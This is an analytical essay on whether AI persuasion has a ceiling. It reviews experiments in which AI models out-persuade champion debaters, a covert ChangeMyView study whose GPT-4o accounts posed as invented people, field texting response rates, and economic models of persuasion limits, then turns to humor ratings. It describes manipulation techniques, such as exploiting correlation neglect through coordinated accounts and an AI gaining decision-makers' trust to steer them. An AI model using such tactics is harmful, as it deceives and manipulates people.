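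Persuasion is therefore leveling off far below the top of the scale. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, a leading model would need about 18 more such increases to bring everyone to 100.

The end of the scale could still matter for people who start near it, but it does not seem to have limited many of the British participants. Dalmiere and colleagues estimated that their persuasion training added 0.146 for people who began with low agreement and only 0.019 for those who began with high agreement. If many of the British participants had run out of scale, the best methods would have helped mainly with opponents. The best combinations instead beat the average conversation by nearly as much among everyone (69 per cent) as among opponents (74 per cent).

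A receiver limit could be well below 100. Someone who thinks a higher minimum wage would help workers but close some shops may settle at 70 whatever anybody says. Hackenburg and colleagues point to psychological theories that predict such hard limits. Any such limit must allow an average shift of at least 15.9 points in a conversation of about nine minutes, because people have already moved that far.

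Longer or repeated conversations might persuade people further, or might only replace the part of the effect that fades. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained. These participants were also paid, and most stayed although they could leave after two turns. People who encounter a political chatbot in ordinary life may not talk to it for nine minutes, and this limit on access could stop persuasion long before their views have moved as far as they can.

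## Can AI persuade better than the best human persuaders?

If the best human persuaders already persuaded people as much as one conversation can, an AI system could match them but never beat them. Researchers led by Kobi Hackenburg tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026, revised November), with four experiments that included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

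In the first three experiments, each receiver rated one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, discussed it with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell receivers whether the partner was a person or an AI model. The models ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A typical conversation took six turns and 14 minutes. The effects below are relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

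| Human persuaders | Number | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI models moved people by about 13 points, significantly more than the tournament winners, debaters or canvassers did. The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 online workers who had competed over three weeks. The debaters included four world champions and eleven continental champions. They chose the ten positions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers, though that work may not have prepared them to persuade people by typing.

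The researchers found no individual human who was as persuasive as the AI. In the first two experiments, AI shifted people's views by 13.9 points, while the best of 275 humans shifted them by an estimated 9.9. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans.

AI's lead was smaller among people who already leaned towards the position. It was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th. Part of this difference may arise because people who already agreed had less room to move up the scale.

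The champion debaters therefore did not persuade people up to their receiver limit, at least when arguing by text with strangers. The researchers accept that experienced politicians or salespeople might do better, and that friends and doctors might too, because people already trust them.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap from both sides. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

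The coached debaters wrote messages that were 19 per cent longer and made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. AI's lead, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

Slowing the AI and shortening its messages made much more difference. Without limits, it wrote 294 words per message and began its reply in under a second, while the debaters had taken 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers made some of the models wait about 92 seconds and keep their messages to about 55 words. These models tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). People stayed for as many turns with the slowed AI as with the ordinary AI, so the ordinary AI's advantage did not come from keeping them talking.

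Much of the humans' disadvantage therefore came from their slowness. The software also prevented them from pasting text or typing while they waited for a reply, so a human with prepared answers might do better.

The tie could mean that there is a limit to how persuasive a 55-word message can be, whoever writes it, but one tie is weak evidence for that. The models followed the same general instruction to supply information whether or not the researchers had slowed them, and a different instruction might work better for 55-word messages.

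### How much can a person take in?

The speed result suggests that AI was more persuasive because it gave more information. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the ordinary AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed AI made about 12. People rated the slowed AI's arguments about 12 points weaker and felt they had learned about 12 points less from it. Their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell only about half as much.

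Across the human and AI groups, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI had no significant advantage over humans. The coached debaters fit this pattern less well. Their 54 per cent increase was only 1.6 claims, so they made fewer than five per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as an AI that made 12. Their individual claims must have been more persuasive, or they must have persuaded people by other means.

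If the difference between the slowed and the ordinary AI comes entirely from the number of claims, then tripling that number added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. A logarithmic curve has no ceiling, but reading time limits how many claims an AI can make in a conversation. The ordinary AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation (6.5 messages of 294 words), which would take nearly eight minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Conversations lasted about 14 minutes, including the time people spent typing replies. The number of claims could perhaps double once more before people had to skim or spend longer talking.

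Whether persuasion would stop there depends on why extra claims persuade, which the experiments don't settle. If each claim adds a little to a person's belief, persuasion should level off when people can't read or remember any more. But a long list may work because it is more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing. A persuader who knew that argument would need only one claim, so reading speed would not limit persuasion. People might also treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without absorbing most of them.

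Receivers do not seem to have checked the claims closely. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether receivers felt that their partner had made things up. False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. This fits the idea that the sheer number of claims persuades people, but receivers may have read every claim carefully and not known which were false.

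### Arguing back

How much people change their minds also depends on how much they resist persuasion, and they seem to resist a machine less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was another participant. In fact, a language model wrote all the replies, and it argued against each participant's initial opinion.

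People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, and were more persuaded as a result. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people. Many said an AI can't really hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed in advance, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind.

Because a language model wrote the replies in both groups, better arguments can't explain the difference. The same person might change their mind more when they believe they are talking to one kind of partner rather than another, so a plateau measured with one kind is not necessarily that person's limit. But most people care less about when to exercise than about immigration, and they might defend a political conviction as hard against a machine as against a person.

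In the expert contests, nobody told the receivers they were talking to AI, so the models did not need this advantage to win. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* suggests that the models' long, fast messages may also have given people less chance to think of objections.

### Donations

People can change a rating on a scale without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. After a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI followed an instruction to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

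Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is fairly uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that giving away a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. The firm's own record supports this objection, since it had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. The £1 maximum also limits what the study can measure, because an appeal that could have won £50 would count the same as one that won £1.

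### ChangeMyView, with and without consent

Two tests of GPT-4o used the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it. In OpenAI's test, the model wrote arguments similar to those on the forum, and contractors rated their quality. According to Linch, GPT-4o reached about the 78th percentile of the human arguments. Researchers in Zurich posted GPT-4o's arguments on the live forum from anonymous accounts, without telling anyone. Their accounts seem to have reached the 98th percentile of real users in how often they changed minds.

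If persuasive skill follows a bell curve, the two results are about 1.3 standard deviations apart. But they measure different things. OpenAI's contractors judged whether an argument was good, while the forum's users reported whether it had changed their own minds.

The Zurich accounts also falsely claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Readers may have been persuaded by the invented experiences rather than the reasoning, so the higher percentile doesn't show that GPT-4o argues better than OpenAI's test suggested.

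The ethical objections to the study are serious, because the researchers experimented on people without their consent and deceived them about painful subjects. They dropped the study after a backlash. Linch agrees that it was unethical but thinks this made it more realistic, because people who misuse AI to persuade others will lie too.

### Few people reply outside the laboratory

People who post on ChangeMyView have asked for arguments, and paid participants have agreed to read them, but most voters have done neither. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* reports that the researchers who ran the large British experiments of 2025 foresaw this problem.

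Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90 per cent of it. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT, including the five in OpenAI's first report on the subject. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying, and none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

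The election comparison is weak evidence about how well AI argues. Polls miss for many reasons, and making an advertisement with AI takes different skills from answering a voter's objections. The influence operations seem to have failed mostly because hardly anyone read what they published.

Text messages come closer to the laboratory experiments because voters can write back, but few do. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that a group supporting a candidate for the state's Supreme Court sent messages from an AI assistant to more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9 per cent. Tadepalli cites a midterm campaign in which 1.7 per cent responded, and only 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in *Science*, reports that a similar share, only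 73 of 8,000 people, were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

The companies that sell these systems report slightly higher rates. CMOtech describes a campaign of nearly 71,000 texts with a response rate of 2 per cent. Nearly 14 per cent of the people who engaged donated, which comes to about 200 donors. The vendors' best response rate was 4.77 per cent, which they called nearly five times the industry standard. That would put the standard at about 1 per cent, so by their account AI does no worse at getting replies than political texts usually do.

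### Separating access from receptiveness

The average effect on everyone a campaign contacts is the product of two quantities:

*average effect = share who engage × average effect on those who engage*

If every Wisconsin voter who replied had moved by 13 points, as people did in the expert contests, the average across everyone texted would have risen by about 0.1 points. A persuader twice as good would have raised it by about 0.2. No poll or election result could reveal a change that small, so we would expect to see no swing even if AI is as persuasive in the field as in the laboratory.

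The share of people who engage sets an access limit. Even a persuader who won over everyone who replied would have won over fewer than one in a hundred of the people texted. A receiver limit would appear only among people who read and answered the arguments, if better arguments stopped persuading them any further. The field reports don't measure whether this happens.

People who reply to a political text may also differ from people who take paid surveys. Tadepalli argues that anyone willing to join a persuasion experiment probably doesn't hold their beliefs very strongly, and that participants trust the AI by default. If so, the laboratory results exaggerate not only how many people engage but also how much the AI persuades those who do.

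Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. He cites an estimate that AI conversations cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The AI's arguments cost very little, but the overall saving is only about a quarter to a half.

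The effect shrinks further with time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* surveyed 2,782 of its participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

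Linch puts AI's present ability between that of the median person and that of the median professional, such as a salesperson or diplomat. This rating is lower than AI's victories over champions would suggest because it covers a much broader set of skills, including building relationships, capturing attention, shaping what large groups believe and inventing ideologies. Linch also trusts a general impression of AI's real-world effects more than the experiments. An AI that few people will listen to rates poorly by this standard, even if it easily persuades those who do listen.

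### Is it too early to tell?

One reply is that the field evidence comes from the first attempts. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported a few days before the midterms that a growing number of campaigns were texting voters with chatbots. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in political texting expect AI to be revolutionary, while others think texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

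More campaigns would mean more conversations, but not necessarily a higher response rate, because voters who get ten such texts a day may answer a smaller share of them. Better opening messages could raise the rate. If they did, some of the apparent access limit would be due to the sender's lack of skill.

AI would gain more access to people if they started the conversations themselves. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and these chatbots don't need to get a reply first. 虎嗅网 warns that a system people used for search, shopping and political information could gain great influence through frequent use, even if each conversation had little effect.

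That depends on whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which the expert contests did not test. If they did add up, and each conversation left a lasting shift of 1.9 points, it would take about seven conversations to produce a lasting shift as large as the initial effect of one.

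## Is there a limit to what any persuader could achieve?

An experiment shows how far its persuaders moved people, but a better persuader might have moved them further. To prove a ceiling exists, we need to know how a listener would respond to every possible message. Economists have worked this out for an ideally rational listener and can calculate her ceiling exactly.

### The prosecutor and the judge

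*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge only wants to be right, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least 50 per cent likely. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which tests to order and which witnesses to call. The judge knows what he chose, and the law requires him to report the full result.

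If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30 per cent who are guilty. He does best with a deliberately imprecise investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of the incriminated defendants are then guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts all 60, even though she knows why he designed the investigation this way.

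No other investigation can do better. An investigation sorts the 100 defendants into groups according to its results, and the judge's belief about each group is the share of guilty people in it. However he sorts them, there are still 30 guilty people in total, so her beliefs must average 30 per cent. At least half of the people she convicts must be guilty. If she convicts a share *p* of all defendants, then

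*0.5 × p ≤ 0.3*, so *p ≤ 0.6*

In general, the ceiling is her starting belief divided by the belief she needs before she will act. If she needed to be 90 per cent sure, the ceiling would fall to 33 per cent.

This calculation does not depend on the prosecutor's intelligence. A smarter prosecutor might find the best investigation sooner or uncover stronger evidence, but stronger evidence also clears more innocent people. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the prosecutor could not gain more under any other rules of communication, even if he could lie or withhold information, because a rational judge would take that possibility into account.

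The ceiling applies to the average over many cases. In a single case, an innocent defendant has a 43 per cent chance of conviction. The investigation also doesn't help the judge, who decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, as many as if she had acquitted everyone.

We can use this model to test whether real listeners resemble the judge. No sender can, on average, make false claims more believable to a rational listener who knows how the sender picks evidence. Suppose an AI system raises people's belief in a set of factual claims when it argues for them and lowers it when it argues against them. One of those shifts must be away from the truth, so these listeners are easier to persuade than the judge.

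### Listeners who misread evidence

People make mistakes when they weigh evidence, but not every mistake removes the ceiling. In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Azrieli and Das (2025) consider a judge who moves only halfway from her old belief to the one the evidence supports. She starts out 25 per cent sure that a defendant is guilty and convicts if she reaches 50 per cent. A prosecutor could get a rational judge with the same starting belief and threshold to convict at most half of defendants. With one investigation, the prosecutor can get this judge to convict at most a third.

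He can do better by continuing to investigate. Even proof of innocence lowers her belief only to 12.5 per cent, so he can order more tests and hope that enough of them wrongly point to guilt. But across innocent defendants, the evidence cannot raise her average belief above 25 per cent, so her belief can reach 50 per cent for at most half of them. Even if she convicts all the guilty, she will convict at most 62.5 per cent of all defendants.

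Neglecting the starting odds is a more dangerous mistake. In *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Kobayashi (2025) shows that a prosecutor can exploit a judge who does this by presenting the case in steps. The judge gives her previous belief too little weight at each update, so even a report with no information moves her towards 50–50. Suppose she replaces the odds of guilt with their square root whenever a report arrives, before weighing it. If she initially puts the chance of guilt at 30 per cent, the best single investigation leads to conviction in 76 per cent of cases. Adding one uninformative report beforehand raises this to 87 per cent, and adding four raises it to 98.

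So the ceiling practically disappears for a judge who convicts when she is 50 per cent sure of guilt. But empty reports can't make her any surer than that. If she needed to be 90 per cent sure, the same trick would never get convictions in more than about 38 per cent of cases.

A persuader faces no ceiling with a listener who mistakes repetition for independent confirmation. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, describes a sender who wants a listener starting at 50–50 to believe the opposite of the truth with at least two-thirds confidence. With one source of information, the sender can succeed a third of the time. With three sources the sender can succeed half the time, with ten two thirds of the time, and with enough sources almost always.

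Suppose the sender uses this trick with ten sources, each of which the listener knows is right 60 per cent of the time. When a claim is true, the sender arranges for all ten to support it a third of the time, and for only four to support it the rest of the time. Each source is still right 60 per cent of the time on average. But when only four support the claim and six oppose it, a listener who thinks the sources are independent will conclude, with 69 per cent confidence, that it is false.

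Levy and colleagues present this as a worst case, because the listener never suspects any coordination and the sender can use as many sources as necessary. One AI system running thousands of social media accounts would come fairly close to meeting the second condition, but people who have heard of such accounts may suspect coordination.

Economists can still calculate a ceiling on persuasion for many other mistakes. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) shows that the method for finding a sender's best policy still works for a large class of faulty updating rules, at least when the sender investigates only once.

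### Listeners who don't know how the sender chose the evidence

The judge knows what the prosecutor investigated. In a review of formal theories of persuasion, Little (2023) counts listeners as rational only if they have this kind of knowledge of the speaker's strategy. Few people know this much about an advertiser or a chatbot.

A listener who is merely unsure can protect herself by allowing for her uncertainty. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) finds conditions under which senders who might have gathered no evidence can still do as well as the original prosecutor. They can't do better against a rational listener, because Kamenica and Gentzkow's ceiling also applies to them.

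The ceiling disappears if the listener is confident and wrong. Suppose a forensic test is right 80 per cent of the time, and the judge thinks the prosecutor ran it once. An incriminating result raises her belief that the defendant is guilty from 30 to 63 per cent, so she convicts. In fact, he runs the test up to ten times and reports only an incriminating result. He gets one for 89 per cent of innocent defendants and almost all guilty ones, so she convicts about 92 per cent of all defendants. If she knew his method, the same result would hardly change her mind.

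A persuader can also reinterpret the evidence without changing it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, give the example of an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor who treats all five alike puts the chance of another success at 57 per cent. The entrepreneur says that everything changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, and the estimate rises to 80 per cent. This story also fits the record better, because the observed sequence has a probability of 8.3 per cent under it and only 1.7 per cent under the investor's own view. An investor who picks the better-fitting story will therefore pick the entrepreneur's, even if it is false.

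The need to fit the evidence limits this kind of persuasion. If listeners accept only stories that explain the evidence at least as well as their own view does, it follows that

*belief afterwards ≤ belief beforehand / probability of the evidence on the listener's own view*

If the evidence has a probability of 80 per cent under the listener's own view, a belief of 30 per cent can rise to at most 37.5 per cent. If that probability is 20 per cent, the formula sets no limit. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that nobody could use one successful free throw to persuade you that a basketball player is the next LeBron James, because ordinary players make free throws all the time. But any particular long and messy record is improbable under almost any view, so large amounts of public data may give persuaders more freedom.

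Their model also suggests why people might seem stubborn in public life and persuadable in experiments. When persuaders compete, each needs a story that fits the facts very well. A story that makes the facts look unsurprising gives people little reason to change their minds, so their beliefs end up near where they began. In most persuasion experiments, people talk to only one persuader.

### Emotion, incentives and social pressure

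Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor can't pay the judge or change what she cares about. If he could, he would not need to change her beliefs. If an emotional speech made her feel that freeing a guilty person is twice as bad as convicting an innocent one, she would convict whenever guilt was at least a third likely, and the ceiling would rise from 60 to 90 per cent. If she came to feel that it was two and a third times as bad, she would convict when guilt was only 30 per cent likely, and so would convict everybody without hearing any evidence.

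The model doesn't cover whether a speech can change someone's values this much, which is a question for psychology. A bribe works in the same way, although most people wouldn't call it persuasion.

Social pressure can even change the facts the listener is judging. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) gives the example of persuading generals that all the others support a coup. A general who believes this may join because opposing the coup alone is dangerous, and if enough generals join, the claim becomes true. The prosecutor can't do this, because persuading the judge that a defendant is guilty doesn't make him guilty.

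A persuader can also look for something that really is in the listener's interest. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that most persuasion works this way. A capable AI could find actions that benefit both itself and the listener, then show honest evidence that they do. Binder considers this a lower bound on how persuasive AI could be, and expects even that bound to be far above human ability for sufficiently intelligent models.

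The judge can only convict or acquit, so we can't infer from her ceiling what a persuader who can think of new options could achieve. But Binder's method works only where there is a shared interest. It might get someone to change jobs or sign a contract, but it would not get them to hand over their savings for nothing.

### Are the best humans already close to the limit?

Since the proof doesn't cover most real persuasion, people who think AI has little room to become more persuasive need other arguments. One comes from the blogger nostalgebraist, who could imagine an AI becoming another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology. He doubted it could become a "super-Hubbard" who attracted even people with no inclination to join a cult.

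Scott Alexander, another blogger, replied that anyone who thinks a quantity stops at the most extreme value observed so far should have to show why. An ancient Athenian might have thought the air could never get much colder than 4°C, because it rarely did in Athens. Physicists later found a lowest possible temperature, but they had careful experiments and a theory to show where it lies. Alexander added that Hubbard isn't the most extreme case. Hitler joined a party of 55 members and ruled Germany within about fifteen years, and Muhammad started with his own family and had converted or conquered Arabia by his death.

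The temperature argument is sound, but it only shows that we shouldn't assume the record is the limit. The limit could still be just above the record. The examples of Hitler and Muhammad are weaker evidence, because the size of a movement depends heavily on luck and circumstances. When Hitler rose to power, Germany had lost a war and was in an economic crisis. Few famous leaders have repeated their success in a different country or period.

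Movements also grow through followers who recruit others. One that grows by 5 per cent a year will be about 130 times larger after a century, and one that grows by 10 per cent nearly 14,000 times larger. So a small difference in how persuasive people find a message can produce an enormous difference in its following, and we can't infer from a huge following that the founder was vastly more persuasive face to face.

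*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports contests in which AI systems beat champion debaters in short text conversations. The best human persuaders the researchers could find were therefore below the limit in that setting, and we no longer need to argue from history to show it. We still need historical evidence for founding a religion, because nobody has run a similar contest for that.

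### Vigilance and evolution

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than we tend to think. They compare a message with what they already believe, examine the reasons for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has an interest in misleading them. Mercier reasons that if listening to others had usually harmed people, they would have evolved to stop listening, so communication could last only if listeners could filter out bad messages. He concludes that most attempts at mass persuasion fail.

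*Risks from AI persuasion* similarly concludes that, in a brief encounter, it should be hard to talk people into important actions if they have no reason to trust the speaker. But it suggests that friends and partners probably influence people much more, and that persuasion today is limited mainly by how much time a persuader can spend with each listener. An AI could spend hours a day with millions of people.

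Vigilance therefore seems to limit strangers more than persuaders in general. People are less vigilant toward someone who shows signs of competence and good intentions, and a persuader can supply those signs, sometimes by really being competent. *What level of capabilities are we talking about here?* suggests that an AI might not need to be especially persuasive if decision-makers had come to trust it after many visible successes and relied on it for their information. Vigilance also works badly when people can't check what they hear, as with the false claims in the expert contests.

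Natural selection may also have brought human persuaders much closer to the limit of what is possible than human mathematicians. Our ancestors gained allies, mates and status by persuading each other, while being able to prove theorems hardly helped anyone have more children. If so, AI should surpass people at mathematics long before it surpasses them at persuasion.

Past selection for persuasive ability is a good reason to expect fewer easy improvements in persuasion, but it doesn't show that people are near the maximum. Selection also improved running, but only within the limits of muscle and bone, and a car is faster than any runner. Human persuaders are similarly limited by having one body, limited memory and slow typing. Selection also acted on listeners, so persuasion and resistance to it may have developed together without either reaching its limit. AI has already beaten champion debaters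 in text conversation, so any delay in surpassing people there has been short.

Chaos in the brain is a different kind of obstacle because it would limit persuaders of any intelligence. Heninger and Johnson argue that it could stop even a superintelligence from gaining precise, long-term control over someone. They also describe forms of chaos in which even the statistics change unpredictably, which would make crowds hard to predict too. But individual neurons behave chaotically only in some circumstances, and researchers don't know how much this affects the behaviour of the whole brain.

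Even if the effect is large, a persuader doesn't have to predict a whole conversation in advance. An AI that reads each reply before writing its next message can correct its course along the way, much as a sailor can reach a harbour without forecasting every gust of wind. Chaos is therefore a bigger obstacle to a manipulator whose plan depends on what one person will do next year than to one who wants to change that person's mind this afternoon.

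### Adding up the advantages

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, finds it absurd to think that humans are near the limit of persuasion. He suggests starting with an AI that imitates the best human persuaders, since we know their level is possible. That AI could also notice every signal the listener gives, draw on far more knowledge and take as long as it needs to think. It could try out thousands of versions of the conversation on simulated people, and it would never lose its temper or make a careless mistake.

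This is a strong argument that the sender can improve, but weaker evidence of how much the listener's reaction would grow, because each advantage might add little once the others are in place. The simulated people could also mislead the AI, just as a flawed reward model can. Leading models, for instance, gained very little from choosing the best of many candidate replies. But much of AI's lead over the debaters came from giving more information in the same time, so at least some of the advantages on Mowshowitz's list change minds.

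A related argument starts from the fact that different people fall for different persuaders. Perhaps no single cult leader or salesperson can win over most people, but most people are susceptible to somebody. An AI that could imitate all of these persuaders, and pick the right one for each listener, would then persuade most people.

How much a combination of persuaders could achieve depends heavily on whether they win over the same people. Suppose there are twenty, and each can convince 10 per cent of the population. If their successes are independent, 88 per cent of people are susceptible to at least one of them. If they all convince the same 10 per cent, combining them adds nothing. The real overlap is probably somewhere in between, and the small benefit found so far from using personal information doesn't settle how large it is. Researchers could measure it by sending several very different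 persuaders to the same people and counting how many of those who resist one are convinced by another.

Linch argues that AI can become significantly more persuasive than the best humans and is reasonably likely to do so in the near future. Linch defines superhuman persuasion as being clearly better than the best people in several important areas, for example better than Bill Clinton at politics and Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. This doesn't require hypnotic messages or arguments that nobody can resist. Linch also counts deception, selective use of true facts, and changing people's emotions, identity or sense of what others believe as persuasion.

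With such a broad definition, no single ceiling can rule out superhuman persuasion. A listener who is perfectly rational about evidence might still give in to loyalty or fear. But the definition also includes many skills that nobody has tested in AI, and success in politics depends on office and reputation as well as skill. Linch concedes that industries built on persuasion have adopted AI about as fast as other office work, and much more slowly than software engineering. If AI already matched professional persuaders at many of their tasks, we would expect faster adoption. Linch also now thinks it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI can do AI research by itself.

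### How large an advantage would matter?

An AI could have a great deal of influence without being more persuasive than the most persuasive humans. An AI service that holds a million conversations a day has about as many in that day as a hundred canvassers have in their careers, so even if it were only slightly more persuasive than a good canvasser, its total effect could be large.

Suppose a fifth of voters regularly discuss politics with the same chatbot, and it persuades a net 5 per cent of them to switch from one candidate to the other. That moves 1 per cent of all votes and changes the margin by 2 percentage points, enough to decide a close election even though the chatbot had no effect on most voters. This calculation assumes that people are willing to have these conversations and that the effect lasts until they vote. The field evidence so far gives little support for either assumption.

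A small advantage also matters less if the other side has it too. Two campaigns with equally good AI models may largely cancel each other out, as Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model of competition suggests. But a company whose chatbot favoured one candidate would often have no opponent in the conversation.

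## Is there a limit to how funny a joke can be?

A comedian on stage has to tell everyone the same joke, although people find different things funny. Suppose one joke amuses 90 per cent of half the audience and 20 per cent of the other half, and a second joke does the reverse. Either joke amuses 55 per cent of the room, so a milder joke that amuses 60 per cent is the best of the three. If nobody could write a better joke for this room, 60 per cent is the ceiling for any single joke. But a comedian who met the listeners one at a time, and told each the joke that suits their half of the audience, would amuse 90 per cent.

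The comedian doesn't need to know the listeners very well. If *p* is the chance of guessing correctly which half a listener belongs to, the share amused is

*0.9 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7 × p*

This beats the milder joke once *p* exceeds 57 per cent, only slightly better than chance. A comedian who guesses right 80 per cent of the time amuses 76 per cent of listeners.

Telling both jokes would also help. If people's reactions to the two jokes are independent, 92 per cent of the room will laugh at least once. This suits a comedian who wants everyone to laugh during the show, but each joke still amuses only 55 per cent of the room.

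A vote on the funniest joke can favor a milder joke with broad appeal. In 2001 and 2002, the psychologist Richard Wiseman ran LaughLab, a website where people around the world rated tens of thousands of jokes. A joke about two hunters won. Wiseman said many other jokes did better with particular groups, but that this one appealed to almost everybody.

### How far do people disagree?

The largest collection of votes on jokes comes from *The New Yorker*. Each week the magazine prints a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in about 6,000 captions. Other readers rate these as unfunny (1), somewhat funny (2) or funny (3). In *Humor in AI*, Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) published more than 250 million of these ratings, covering 2.2 million captions from 365 contests. The average caption scored 1.21, and even the ten best in each contest averaged 1.82, less than "somewhat funny".

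An average of 1.82 could mean that 41 per cent of readers find the caption funny and the rest find it unfunny, or that 82 per cent find it somewhat funny and the rest unfunny. In the first case, a comedian who could identify the right 41 per cent would get the top mark from all of them. In the second, knowing the readers would help much less.

One person's choice is a weak predictor of what the crowd prefers. When Zhang and colleagues asked paid online workers to choose between a caption from the top ten and one ranked about 1,000th, the workers picked the higher-ranked caption only 61 per cent of the time. Specialists agree with each other more. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of captions to five well-known cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts associated with the contest. Two of them typically agreed on 77 per cent of pairs when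 a top caption was paired with one ranked about 1,000th, and on 68 per cent when the ranks were about 30 and 300.

When all the jokes are fairly good, agreement between judges can fall close to chance. In *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), three people judged 60 pairs of AI-written jokes, and all three agreed on 31.7 per cent of the pairs. If they had chosen at random, they would have agreed on about 25 per cent.

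*HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), from a companion project, reports moderate agreement between three people on 90 close pairs. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.42, where 0 should mean chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement. But the project recorded each vote as the name of the winning model, so alpha defines chance as picking any of the project's nine models, although each pair offered only two. If the nine models won equally often, names picked at random would disagree 89 per cent of the time, while people who tossed a coin between the two models in each pair would disagree 50 per cent of the time. The coin-tossers would therefore score 1 − 0.50/0.89, or 0.44, so the reported 0.42 may reflect very little real agreement.

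People who disagree about which of two closely matched jokes is funnier may have different tastes or may just be guessing, as with the listeners who split evenly between synthetic voices. A comedian could gain from knowing who is listening only if tastes differ. Showing people the same pair twice would help distinguish taste from guessing, but none of these projects reports doing so.

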